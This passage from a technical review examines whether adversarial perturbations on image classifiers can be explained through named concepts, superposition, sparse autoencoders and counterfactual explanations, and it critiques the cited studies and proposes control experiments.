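They first factorised the activations of clean and attacked images separately and matched the resulting concepts. When they attacked fire trucks towards "taxi" in ResNet-18, a concept for the windshield highlighted different areas, and one for the bottom of the cabin dropped from first to third in importance. The iterated sign attack also produced a new component that they could not interpret. The Carlini–Wagner attack makes smaller changes, and in this example every concept still had a recognisable counterpart, though the order of importance shifted (rank correlation 0.6).

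Some of these changes might appear without an attack, since factorising two different sets of activations rarely gives identical components. To estimate how much change to expect, one could add random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbations to the same photographs and factorise the resulting activations.

Next, they applied PCA to Δ itself. The table gives the percentage of components needed to hold half of the variance. (The iterated sign attack gave almost the same figures as PGD.)

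| Network and channels in the layer | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, 512 | 8.6% | 6.5% | 0.4% |
| SqueezeNet, 512 | 8.9% | 9.4% | 0.9% |
| MobileNet, 960 | 3.8% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-18, 512 | 11.5% | 10.4% | 1.1% |
| ResNet-50, 2,048 | 2.7% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

The full range is 0.3% to 11.5%, but everything below 1.3% comes from the patches, which put the same visible object into every picture. For the gradient attacks, it took between about 22 and 59 components to explain half of the variance, and between 12.1% and 58.3% of all components to explain 90%. Mikriukov and colleagues conclude that a perturbation consists of a few meaningful directions. The variance is indeed far from evenly spread, but the activations of ordinary photographs are usually also concentrated in some directions, so the concentration may come from the layer rather than the attack. Variance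 also doesn't measure whether a direction is meaningful.

Their strongest result concerns what single components can do. They used NMF to find three components of Δ and moved the clean activations gradually along each one:

h(x) + γ · (Δ · m) m

Here m is a component scaled to length 1, and Δ · m is the distance that the actual perturbation moves along it. At γ = 0 the activations are clean, and at γ = 1 they include that component of the attack in full. One or more of the three components, typically the two most prominent, raised the network's confidence in the target class and lowered its confidence in the original class, though more slowly than the whole perturbation did. The third usually supported the original class. The test also included values of γ above 1. A component that succeeds only at γ = 3 needs three times its strength in the real attack.

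NMF cannot handle negative numbers, so Mikriukov and colleagues set the negative entries of Δ to zero before looking for components. In the three-channel example, an attack that turns a wheel into a window has Δ = (−2, 0, 2). Zeroing the negative entry leaves (0, 0, 2), which has half the energy and omits the loss of the wheel. The method is therefore poorly suited to finding masking.

Finally, they compared the components of different attacks by cosine similarity. Components from different attack methods often pointed in similar directions, and the patches stood out most. For ResNet-50 and the target "taxi", they compared 63 vectors, with three components for each combination of seven starting classes and three attacks. About 40 fell into two large clusters, which mixed attacks starting from vehicles, animals and fruit. Other targets and networks also had at least one large cluster.

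So the directions depend little on the starting class, but this regularity does not require a concept. Every attack towards "taxi" has to raise the taxi score, and a layer close to the output may have one main direction that does so, whether or not it stands for anything people would recognise. The reported comparison also can't show that the directions are specific to the target, because it keeps the target fixed. That would require comparing taxi vectors with vectors for another target, such as "banana". Finally, vectors without negative entries tend to have high cosine similarity even when they are unrelated. Two long vectors of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a similarity of about 0.75, so the clusters need to be compared with a baseline of unrelated non-negative vectors with similar sparsity.

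### Units and probes with names

Xu and colleagues approached the problem in their 2019 work through units whose concepts are already known. They began with the pixels. They divided each attacked image into squares of 13 × 13 pixels, removed the perturbation from one square at a time, and recorded two effects: how much the true class's score recovered (d₀) and how much the target's score fell (dₜ). The ratio

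r = log₂(dₜ / d₀)

is above 1 if the square's perturbation promotes the target at least twice as much as it suppresses the true class, and below −1 in the opposite case.

They compared these squares with class activation maps, which highlight the regions that contribute to a given class. In an attack that turned a Japanese spaniel into a bullfrog, the suppressing squares were on the spaniel's face, and the promoting squares were where the network now located the bullfrog's face. Confining an attack to the region that mattered for the true class could make it much less efficient. For a flatworm attacked towards "knot", the largest distortion of any square rose from 0.25 to 1.2, apparently because the evidence for a knot needed to be outside that region. Suppression and promotion resemble masking and the generation effect, but suppression and promotion are changes in scores, so a promoting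 square need not contain anything that looks like a frog.

Xu and colleagues applied network dissection to a ResNet-152. This method compares the image area where a unit is most active with areas people labelled by colour, texture, material, part, object or scene. A unit whose active area overlaps enough with areas labelled "lamp" counts as a lamp detector. They then ran an untargeted PGD attack and ranked units by how much the attack changed their active areas. In most comparisons, the units whose areas changed most matched human labels significantly better than randomly chosen units did, especially in deep layers.

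For example, when an attack changed the network's prediction from "table lamp" to "studio couch", an early-layer unit for the colour orange and a late-layer unit for lamps became less active, while a late-layer unit for sofas became more active. When an attack changed "airliner" to "seashore", activity shifted from the airplane unit to a beach unit, but the unit for blue stayed active, as expected for two classes that share that colour.

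The random units are a good control that Mikriukov and colleagues lacked. But this control does not show that the stronger effect on nameable units is specific to attacks, because nameable units may react more to any disturbance, including random noise.

An exploratory experiment tracked named concepts during attacks on CLIP, a network that matches images with text. The researchers labelled photographs of 36 kinds of fruit and vegetables by colour, shape and background, and trained a probe for each concept at each layer. When an attack pushed a photograph of a lemon towards "tomato", the last layer's probe for an oval shape became less active and its probe for a sphere became active. The sphere probes at the first and middle layers did not change. When the attack pushed a lemon towards "banana", the probe for yellow did not change.

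The result for yellow suggests that the attack did not disrupt every probe indiscriminately. But these are single examples, and the sphere probe may be partly a tomato detector. If many of the round objects in its training photographs are tomatoes, anything that raises the score for "tomato" will also raise the score for "sphere", even if the network has no separate representation of roundness.

The same problem affects a larger study of RIVAL10, the ten-class collection with object masks. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) used CLIP to describe the activations of a ResNet-18 in words. They trained a linear map from the ResNet's last internal layer to CLIP's, to compare an image's activations with the text for each of 18 attributes, such as "wheels" or "ears". They then recorded which of two attributes fitted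 better, so for a truck, "wheels" should fit better than "tail".

A PGD attack with a max-norm budget of 8/255 reduced the network's accuracy from 96.73% to zero. For trucks, it changed most of these comparisons, including "wheels" against "tail" and "metallic" against "long snout", though a few, such as "rectangular" against "horns", hardly changed. When the attack made the network mistake other objects for trucks, most of the truck comparisons came out as they would for a real truck, so the attacked activations moved towards the named attributes of the wrong class. But the attributes of a truck tend to occur together, so the comparisons cannot show whether an attack adds wheels or raises everything associated with trucks. A better test would use attributes that vary within a class, such as trucks with and without lettering.

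Hu and colleagues also traced 93.27% of the errors under attack to the encoder (all layers but the last) rather than the final layer, which picks the class. They traced only 61 of 145 ordinary errors (42%) to the encoder. Some difference is inevitable, because an attack on the image can only change the answer by changing what the encoder passes on. They describe the network as robust to L2 attacks because it kept 96.3% accuracy, but they used the same budget, 8/255, for both L2 and max-norm attacks. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, a max-norm budget of 8/255 allows a change with an L2 size 388 times as large. The L2 attack was probably too weak to reveal anything about robust concepts.

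Results from other tests are mixed. In *What's Pulling the Strings?* (2025), attacks on two CIFAR-10 airplanes weakened a model's attention to the word "Airplane". In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, however, a one-step attack made a network classify images as zebras, but their scores for the striped concept were distributed differently from those of real zebras. A network can evidently classify an image as a zebra without stripes playing their usual role.

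### Features that share directions

The superposition account predicts that an attack will change many features that have nothing to do with either class. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked this out for a small linear network. Each input value is evidence for one class, and the network compresses the inputs into fewer dimensions than there are classes. If vᵢ is the direction that input i takes in the compressed layer, and w_s and w_t are the directions from which the network reads the source and target classes, the best L2 perturbation satisfies

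δᵢ ∝ vᵢ · (w_t − w_s)

Suppose four classes share two dimensions, with one input each, and the attacker wants to turn a truck into a car.

| Class | Direction | Relative change to its input |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | (1, 0) | −1 |
| Car | (0, 1) | +1 |
| Ship | (−0.6, 0.8) | +1.4 |
| Horse | (0.8, −0.6) | −1.4 |

About 66% of the attack energy goes into changing the evidence for ships and horses, because those changes also move the network's representation from truck to car. If the four directions were perpendicular, the attacker would change only the evidence for trucks and cars. So even when parts of a perturbation can be named, it can be misleading to treat them as reasons for the new prediction.

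In the artificial networks, PGD perturbations matched this formula with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with 0.00 for random directions. When every class had its own dimension, none of 1,000 attempts produced a successful attack that left the true class unchanged. Attacks transferred to other networks 98% of the time when the training data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement of features, but only 5% of the time when the arrangement was free to vary.

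Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer just before the output. An attack from "truck" to "car" suppressed "horse" and promoted "ship", as expected from the overlaps between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Part of the 0.89 comes from having only two dimensions. If the class directions are evenly spread, even a random shift that favours the target over the source would give a correlation of roughly 0.64 on average.

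Another result counts against superposition in the last layer as the main cause of vulnerability. Widening that layer from two dimensions to ten reduced the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. The overlap seems to have affected which classes the attack disturbed far more than whether it succeeded. Earlier layers may still have had substantial superposition. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary.

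Gorton and Lewis go further and suggest it may be the primary cause. Their evidence from a real network includes a test with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In the last stage of a ResNet-18, clean images activated an average of 126 features, and images attacked with PGD activated 351. The increase is consistent with an attack that uses many overlapping features. But images attacked with the one-step sign method activated only 128, and Gorton and Lewis did not compare the attacks with random noise. The autoencoder may also use more features simply because attacked activations differ from those it was trained on.

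*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) complicates the related claim that adversarial training reduces superposition, in which features share directions. Across several kinds of network, adversarial training reduced the number of features that narrow networks represented but increased it in wide ones. If superposition alone explained adversarial vulnerability, we would expect adversarial training to reduce it in all of them.

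In *Concept-SAE*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained some of an autoencoder's features to indicate whether a named concept, such as a beard, is present and where, and left the other features free. One-step sign attacks on a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer usually made the concept scores less decisive, though the scores became more decisive in the transformer's earliest layers on ImageNet. Editing the scores for "beard" and "Adam's apple" also corrected some ordinary errors in classifying faces as male or female. Ding and colleagues did not report testing whether restoring an attacked image's concept scores to their clean values brings back the right answer.

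One current use of autoencoders is to detect attacks. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) takes features from a model that describes pictures and ranks them by how much more active they are on attacked images than on clean ones. This is enough to detect an attack, but a feature can rank highly without having a name or causing the model's error.

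### Controls for concept tests

Concept directions should first be compared with random ones. In a layer with 512 channels, a random direction holds an average of 1/512, or 0.2%, of a perturbation's energy, and its cosine similarity with Δ is usually within 0.09 of zero. Values only slightly above these are not evidence that the perturbation involves the concept. Concept directions can easily exceed them, though, because natural activations vary along relatively few of the available directions. Harder baselines include probes for unrelated concepts and probes trained to separate two arbitrary groups of photographs.

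A comparison with random perturbations of equal size is just as important. *Adversarial TCAV* (2020) argues that attacked images move further from a learned concept as the attack gets stronger, but random noise might have a similar effect. Flipping the perturbation, as Elsayed and colleagues did for human viewers, is a stricter control because it also preserves the texture. In Stevinson and colleagues' preliminary tests on CLIP, the attack reduced accuracy on the chosen images from 100% to zero, while random noise left it at 98%.

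In the same tests, the researchers also checked whether the autoencoder could represent the attack. They replaced the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the network continue. Accuracy on attacked images stayed at 1% to 2% for three of the four layers tested, so the reconstruction had kept what misled the network. At the last layer, it rose to 11%, while accuracy on clean images fell to 86%, so conclusions about features at that layer are less certain.

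Probes need a similar check, since attacks can fool them as well as classifiers. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) shows that subtle changes to the example images can give a probe a misleading direction. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes attacks on networks that predict concepts before classes. These attacks erase or add a concept without changing the predicted class, so a changed concept score does not by itself explain a changed prediction.

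High accuracy on clean photographs is therefore not enough to validate a probe. Researchers can train several probes for the same concept on different examples and check whether they agree on attacked images. They can also attack an image towards a class that shares the concept, as with the lemon and the banana. The probe's score should then stay the same.

Even a reliable probe only shows that a concept's representation changed along with the prediction. Mikriukov and colleagues tested whether adding one component was enough to mislead the network. The complementary test is to remove that component and keep the rest of the attack:

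h(x) + Δ − (Δ · m) m

The attack depends on a component if removing it returns the network to the right answer and removing random directions with the same share of the energy does not.

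## Deciding whether a perturbation explains a prediction

A perturbation can lie on the object, look like something and shift a named concept without explaining why the network gave its answer. An explanation has to meet four requirements:

- It is faithful, meaning that it describes what this particular network computes.
- It points to the parts of the image on which the answer depended.
- A person can understand it.
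- It supports a claim of the form "had this been different, the prediction would have changed".

Every successful perturbation meets the last requirement, but only in a weak sense. If an attack turns "dog" into "cat", those slightly different pixel values would have made the network predict "cat". This is also true of any successful one-step sign attack, even though its perturbation doesn't highlight any particular part of the image and usually looks like noise.

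A true counterfactual explanation can also include changes that made no difference. Suppose a bank's model rejects a woman's loan application, and she learns that it would have accepted a man with a higher salary. If the higher salary alone would have been enough, the explanation is true but wrongly suggests that her gender mattered. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) uses a similar case to argue that a counterfactual explanation has to be the closest alternative, because otherwise it shows only that a change is sufficient. A perturbation that alters 150,000 values may contain many unnecessary changes. Even the smallest successful perturbation is smallest only under the chosen norm, and many others may work about equally well.

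### Attacks and counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a meaningful change to an input that would have led to a different prediction. For the loan, it might be a higher salary and one fewer outstanding debt. An attacker could instead find that listing two more pets on the form gets the loan approved. In both cases, the search looks for an input x′ that is close to x and gets the desired answer:

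minimise d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), desired answer)

Here d measures the distance between the inputs, d′ measures how far the model's output is from the desired answer, and λ sets the balance between them.

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when the two searches give the same result. For a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, one standard explanation method minimises (f(x′) − s)² + λ‖x′ − x‖₂², where s is the target score and λ now weights the distance. The solution is

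x′ − x = (s − f(x)) · w / (λ + ‖w‖₂²)

As λ approaches zero, this becomes (s − f(x)) · w / ‖w‖₂². When s is set to zero, which is the score at which the prediction changes, the result is exactly the step that DeepFool takes. The Carlini–Wagner attack gives the same result with a suitable setting. Pawelczyk and colleagues state a non-zero λ for the exact match, but with that value their formula falls short of the target score. The formula reaches the target as λ approaches zero, so the equivalence still holds. On a linear image classifier, this explanation method would therefore return an L2 attack.

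They also compared explanations and attacks on tables of personal data, such as records used to predict income or decide on bail. For each person, they ranked the features by how much each method changed them. The average rank correlation between an explanation method and an attack was 0.90 to 1.00 when both followed gradients or both searched through a generative model, and 0.63 to 0.86 when one used gradients and the other a generative model. The type of search therefore affected the rankings more than whether the method was called an attack or an explanation.

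To make the comparison fair, however, Pawelczyk and colleagues allowed every feature to change. Explanation methods often hold some features fixed, such as age, because people can't act on advice to become younger. The results show that the underlying searches are alike, but not that explanations still resemble attacks when some features are fixed.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent. They argue that the difference is semantic, because people can talk about a salary but not about a single pixel value. They conclude that explaining deep networks satisfactorily will require ways to interpret what the hidden layers represent.

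Freiesleben replies that meaningful inputs cannot be the defining difference, because attackers also target tables of named features, as the example of the pets shows. Researchers have also produced apparently meaningful counterfactual images without using a network's higher-level concepts. Freiesleben proposes two other differences:

- An adversarial example has to be misclassified. A counterfactual may be classified correctly or incorrectly.
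- A counterfactual has to be as close as possible to the original. An adversarial example only has to be close enough.

The argument for the first difference uses a hypothetical classifier that is always right. This classifier would still have counterfactuals, such as a handwritten 3 altered until it really is a 9, but it would have no adversarial examples, because those require a mistake. This shows that the two concepts differ, but it doesn't settle whether a given perturbation explains anything, because the true label is a fact about the picture and not about the network. By these definitions, the smallest perturbation that makes a network classify a dog photograph as a cat is both a counterfactual and an adversarial example. The perturbation does not describe the network any less well because the network is wrong about the new picture.

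Browne and Swift's point about meaning is more useful here as a requirement for a good explanation than as a definition. Freiesleben leaves open whether a better distance measure would produce fewer adversarial examples on images. Several researchers have in effect tried this by changing the distance measure, the set of images or the kinds of change an attack may make.

### Constraints taken from the network itself

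Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020), in *Attack to Explain Deep Representation*, argue that a perturbation for one image mostly reflects the peculiarities of that image. They therefore compute a universal perturbation p aimed at one target class:

max over p of the average, over images I, of P(network labels I + p as the target), with ‖p‖₂ ≤ 10

They used 256 random ImageNet photographs, none from the target class, and stopped when the average probability reached 0.8. One "seed" photograph counts more than the others, so a different seed gives a different picture of the same class. A refinement step feeds the perturbation to the network, finds the areas that most strongly activate its last convolutional layer, multiplies the perturbation there by five and erases it elsewhere. The search then continues, and the refinement repeats every 50 rounds until round 300.

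For normally trained networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the published examples show patterns that people can associate with the target class, such as nails or centipedes. Each pattern comes from a single network, not from averaging over several. The evaluation is weak because Jalwana and colleagues report no recognition test with people and give no numbers for their claim that other networks also recognised the patterns with high confidence. The refinement also picks out the clearest areas, so the final picture does not show how much of the original perturbation was readable.

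A pattern that moves 256 unrelated photographs towards "nail" shows what the network associates with nails in general, not why it gave one particular photograph its label. *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the work, adds a more specific attack. It looks for one perturbation that makes the network label a whole class, such as ostriches, as German shepherds while having little effect on other classes.

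For individual images, Elliott, Law and Russell (2021), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, change the distance instead. They suggest that ordinary attacks exploit changes that start small and grow from layer to layer, so they penalise changes in the network's internal responses:

(M(x′) − T)² + λ′ · Σₗ ‖hₗ(x′) − hₗ(x)‖₂² + λ · ‖x′ − x‖₂²

M is the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class, so a negative M means the prediction has changed. T is the target for M, which they usually set to −2, and hₗ is the response of layer l. They squared the resulting perturbation, averaged it over the colour channels and usually blurred it to get a map of important pixels. The table compares this map with Grad-CAM and with a map from the same attack without the penalty on internal responses.

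| Test | Without penalty | With penalty | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation error (lower is better) | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Pointing game (higher is better) | 81.2% | 85.1% | 86.6% |

The localisation test draws a box around the largest highlighted area and counts an error if that box overlaps too little with the annotators' box. The pointing game checks whether the map's strongest point lies on the object. Both tests measure agreement with people about where the object is, so a map that faithfully showed a network relying on the background would score badly. Deletion and insertion come closer to testing faithfulness, because they measure how the network's response changes as the most highlighted pixels are turned grey or restored to a blurred copy of the image.

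The penalty improved all four results, but the attack already did fairly well without it. The results also came from different settings, because Elliott and colleagues chose different layers to penalise for localisation, for deletion and insertion, and for the pointing game. They also replaced the network's learned weights with untrained ones, layer by layer. In the examples shown, the highlighted areas spread away from the objects and mostly disappeared. This is good evidence that the maps depend on what the network has learned, though it comes from only three pictures judged by eye.

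These results seem to conflict with those of Azizmalayeri and Rohban, whose perceptual penalty moved perturbations towards the background. The conflict may come from the measures, since squaring and blurring give more weight to concentrated peaks, while F2B averages the absolute changes. The networks also differed, as Elliott and colleagues penalised changes inside the attacked network, while Azizmalayeri and Rohban took their perceptual distance from a separately trained one. Computing F2B for both kinds of perturbation on the same network would show whether the conflict is real.

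Even a good map shows only where to look. The perturbations of Elliott and colleagues are invisible at their actual strength, so they show that the butterfly matters but not what about it matters.

### Constraints from generators and robust networks

To get changes that people can describe, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, attack through BigGAN, a network that generates realistic images. They change the generator's internal values instead of the pixels and paste the resulting patch into photographs. With δ for the change inside the generator, they minimise

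average over photographs, positions and distortions of [ loss for the target class + penalties on the patch ]

One penalty discourages fine-grained patterns. Others can make the patch look realistic and recognisable while keeping it from resembling the target class, since we would learn nothing from a picture of a fly that makes a network predict "fly". The patches cover a sixteenth of the picture and are plainly visible, so they are not small perturbations in the usual sense.

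The patches fooled a ResNet-50 far more effectively than natural images of the target class, which gave that class an average confidence of only 0.0024 when pasted in. Casper and colleagues also printed the ten best of 100 generated patches and photographed each beside nine objects. The printed patches gave the target class an average confidence of 0.312, with a standard deviation of 0.318.

Casper and colleagues' most useful test checked whether the visible content of a patch explains its effect. Patches that made the network classify bees as flies contained coloured circles, which suggested that the network classifies a bee with colourful balls as a fly. But the patches could also have worked through a pattern that nobody noticed. The researchers therefore pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network's prediction changed from "bee" with 55% confidence to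 "fly" with 97%. The traffic light was a natural image, so a pattern hidden in the generated patch cannot explain the change.

The success rate of such predictions is unknown. For each pair of classes, the researchers show the six photographs out of 50 in which the pasted object most raised confidence in the target class, and in most cases they tried up to ten objects. Some insertions would probably have looked successful by chance. Reporting results for all 50 photographs, and for unrelated objects of the same size, would make the evidence much stronger.

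Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, use no generator. They make a perturbation easier to read by confining it to a few compact areas. For ImageNet, they cover the picture with overlapping windows of 16 × 16 pixels and add this penalty to the classification loss:

Σ over windows b of [ 1 − exp( −(sum of δᵢ² in window b) / 2σ² ) ]

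When σ is large, the penalty behaves much like the squared L2 norm. As σ shrinks, each window adds almost 1 to the penalty if anything in it changes and 0 otherwise, so changing fewer windows keeps the penalty low. A second penalty limits the largest changes. On a normally trained ResNet-152, this untargeted attack always succeeded and changed an average of 1,342 pixels, compared with 9,324 for the earlier block attack by Xu and colleagues.

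Heshmati and colleagues also report a better "interpretability score". Like the measure of Xu and colleagues, it reflects how much of the perturbation falls in regions that matter to the network. The network determines those regions, so a high score does not mean that a person can interpret the perturbation. Heshmati and colleagues acknowledge that, on normally trained networks, the perturbations lie only partly on the object and show how the network processes the image rather than anything meaningful to people.

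They therefore generated counterfactual images by attacking two highly robust networks. The changes were visible, and in the examples they resembled features of the new class, such as a snail. The evidence is two photographs, with no recognition test. An older attack on the same networks produced changes that looked like noise, so a readable result depends on the constraints on the attack as well as the robustness of the network.

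Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) combine several of these aids in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*. They start from a targeted PGD attack, use a diffusion model to filter out meaningless noise, and penalise changes to spurious factors. Finally, they restore the parts of the photograph that did not need to change. They report a better balance than earlier methods between changing the prediction, altering the image little and keeping it realistic.

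Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, change the network instead of the explanation method. During training, they repeatedly search for counterfactuals by following the network's own gradients. Once the network confidently assigns a counterfactual to the target class, they compare it with real examples of that class and penalise the difference. They use unfinished counterfactuals as adversarial examples, much as in adversarial training. The method made counterfactuals up to 90% less implausible and the networks more robust. When they held certain features fixed, the changes needed to reach a different answer became 19% smaller on average. But the resulting explanations apply only to the newly trained network, so they don't explain why an older network rejected a loan last year.

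### Does the meaning come from the network?

Any of these constraints may itself make a perturbation look meaningful. A generator trained on photographs produces images that look like photographs, whatever network it attacks. An average over networks shows what those networks share, and an adversarially trained network may respond to different features from the normally trained network being studied. The perturbation would then be readable because of the method and would reveal little about the network being studied.

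A linear score shows how large the problem can be. Suppose a generator allows only realistic changes, and let w_on be the part of the weights w that lies along those changes. With an L2 budget of ε, an unrestricted attack can move the score by ε‖w‖₂, but an attack through the generator can move it by only ε‖w_on‖₂. If w_on accounts for 2% of the squared norm of w, the generator attack moves the score √0.02, or about 14%, as far. Its perturbation has to be about seven times as large to have the same effect, and it leaves out the other 98% of the squared norm. The perturbation would look just as realistic if w_on accounted for only 0.1%.

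Altmeyer and colleagues make the same point about counterfactuals in general. A method can find plausible counterfactuals for a model that is also highly vulnerable to implausible ones. Akhtar and colleagues also consider it an open question whether images from a classifier-guided generator are faithful to the classifier.

The penalty on spurious factors is a particularly clear case. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the network may rely on these factors, but leave them unchanged because changing them often gives no useful advice. For a traffic sign, for example, they consider the shape spurious and the content causally relevant. If a network recognised stop signs mainly by their shape, an explanation that kept the shape fixed would hide that reliance from an engineer who needs to know about it. The same would apply to a network that identified ships by the water around them.

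A good reply to the objection is that a constrained perturbation still has to change the prediction of the network under test, and the generator cannot make that happen by itself. If adding coloured circles to a bee changes the answer to "fly", the network does respond to that picture, however it was made. The constraint affects which of the network's real responses we find. This reply supports the claim that changing a feature can change the prediction, but not the claim that the network mostly relies on that feature.

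An attack without such constraints is not neutral either, because the choice of norm partly determines the result. Removing the generator would still leave the norm as a constraint, and the norm has less to do with how people see.

Jalwana and colleagues reply that their method uses no outside assumptions, since both the gradients and the refinement come from the attacked network. This rules out a generator as a possible source of meaning, but the refinement still selects what to show. Casper and colleagues have a stronger reply, because they used their generator only to suggest a hypothesis and then tested that hypothesis on natural photographs.

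To make other cases easier to judge, researchers could report how much larger a constrained perturbation has to be than an unconstrained one with the same effect, which shows how much of the network's sensitivity the constraint ignores. They could also repeat the procedure on a network with random weights, as Elliott and colleagues did, and on differently trained networks. If a readable picture of the target class appears even with random weights, it comes from the method.

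### A worked judgement

Suppose an L2 attack changes a normally trained network's prediction for a photograph from "dog" to "cat". The dog covers 40% of the picture, and 73% of the attack energy lies on it. The perturbation looks like noise, but an average of the perturbations computed for 270 other networks shows the outline of a dog.

| Claim | Judgement | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| This change to the picture changes the answer | Supported | None |
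| The perturbation is stronger on the dog than on the background | Supported for this attack and picture | For a claim about dogs rather than the middle of the frame, more pictures and masks from other images |
| The changes on the dog fool the network | Open | Add each part alone, then attack each region alone |
| This perturbation contains a recognisable dog | Supported only for the average | Show people the perturbation from this network |
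| The recognisable part fools this network | Open | Remove that part, restore the original strength and test again |
| The attack works through a named concept, such as a muzzle | Open | Remove the concept's direction from the activations, with random directions as a control |
| The network first answered "dog" because of these features | Not supported | Change the features in natural photographs and predict the results beforehand |

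The 73% is a real concentration on the dog, because a pixel there has on average about four times as much energy as a background pixel.

Squaring the cosine similarity between this network's perturbation and the average gives the share of the perturbation's energy that lies along the averaged outline. A similarity of 0.3 would mean 9%, leaving 91% of the energy in directions that the outline does not show. If the network responds almost linearly and the perturbation follows its gradient, the outline would also supply only about 9% of the change in score. A similarity of 0.9 would give 81%, making the outline a much better description of the attack. The effect of removing the outline would still need to be tested, because deep networks are not linear and a small part of the perturbation can take the score past the point where the answer changes.

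The last claim in the table needs a different kind of evidence, because the attack shows how to change the network's answer, not how the network reached it. If the average suggests that the ears matter, a researcher could take new dog photographs and cover the ears in some and an equally large patch of flank in others. The researcher should write down the expected drop in the "dog" score before running the network, and report the result for every photograph. If covering the ears lowers the score much more than covering the flank, the network uses the ears to recognise dogs. If it doesn't, the perturbation still shows one way to fool the network, but the ears are not the reason it answered "dog".
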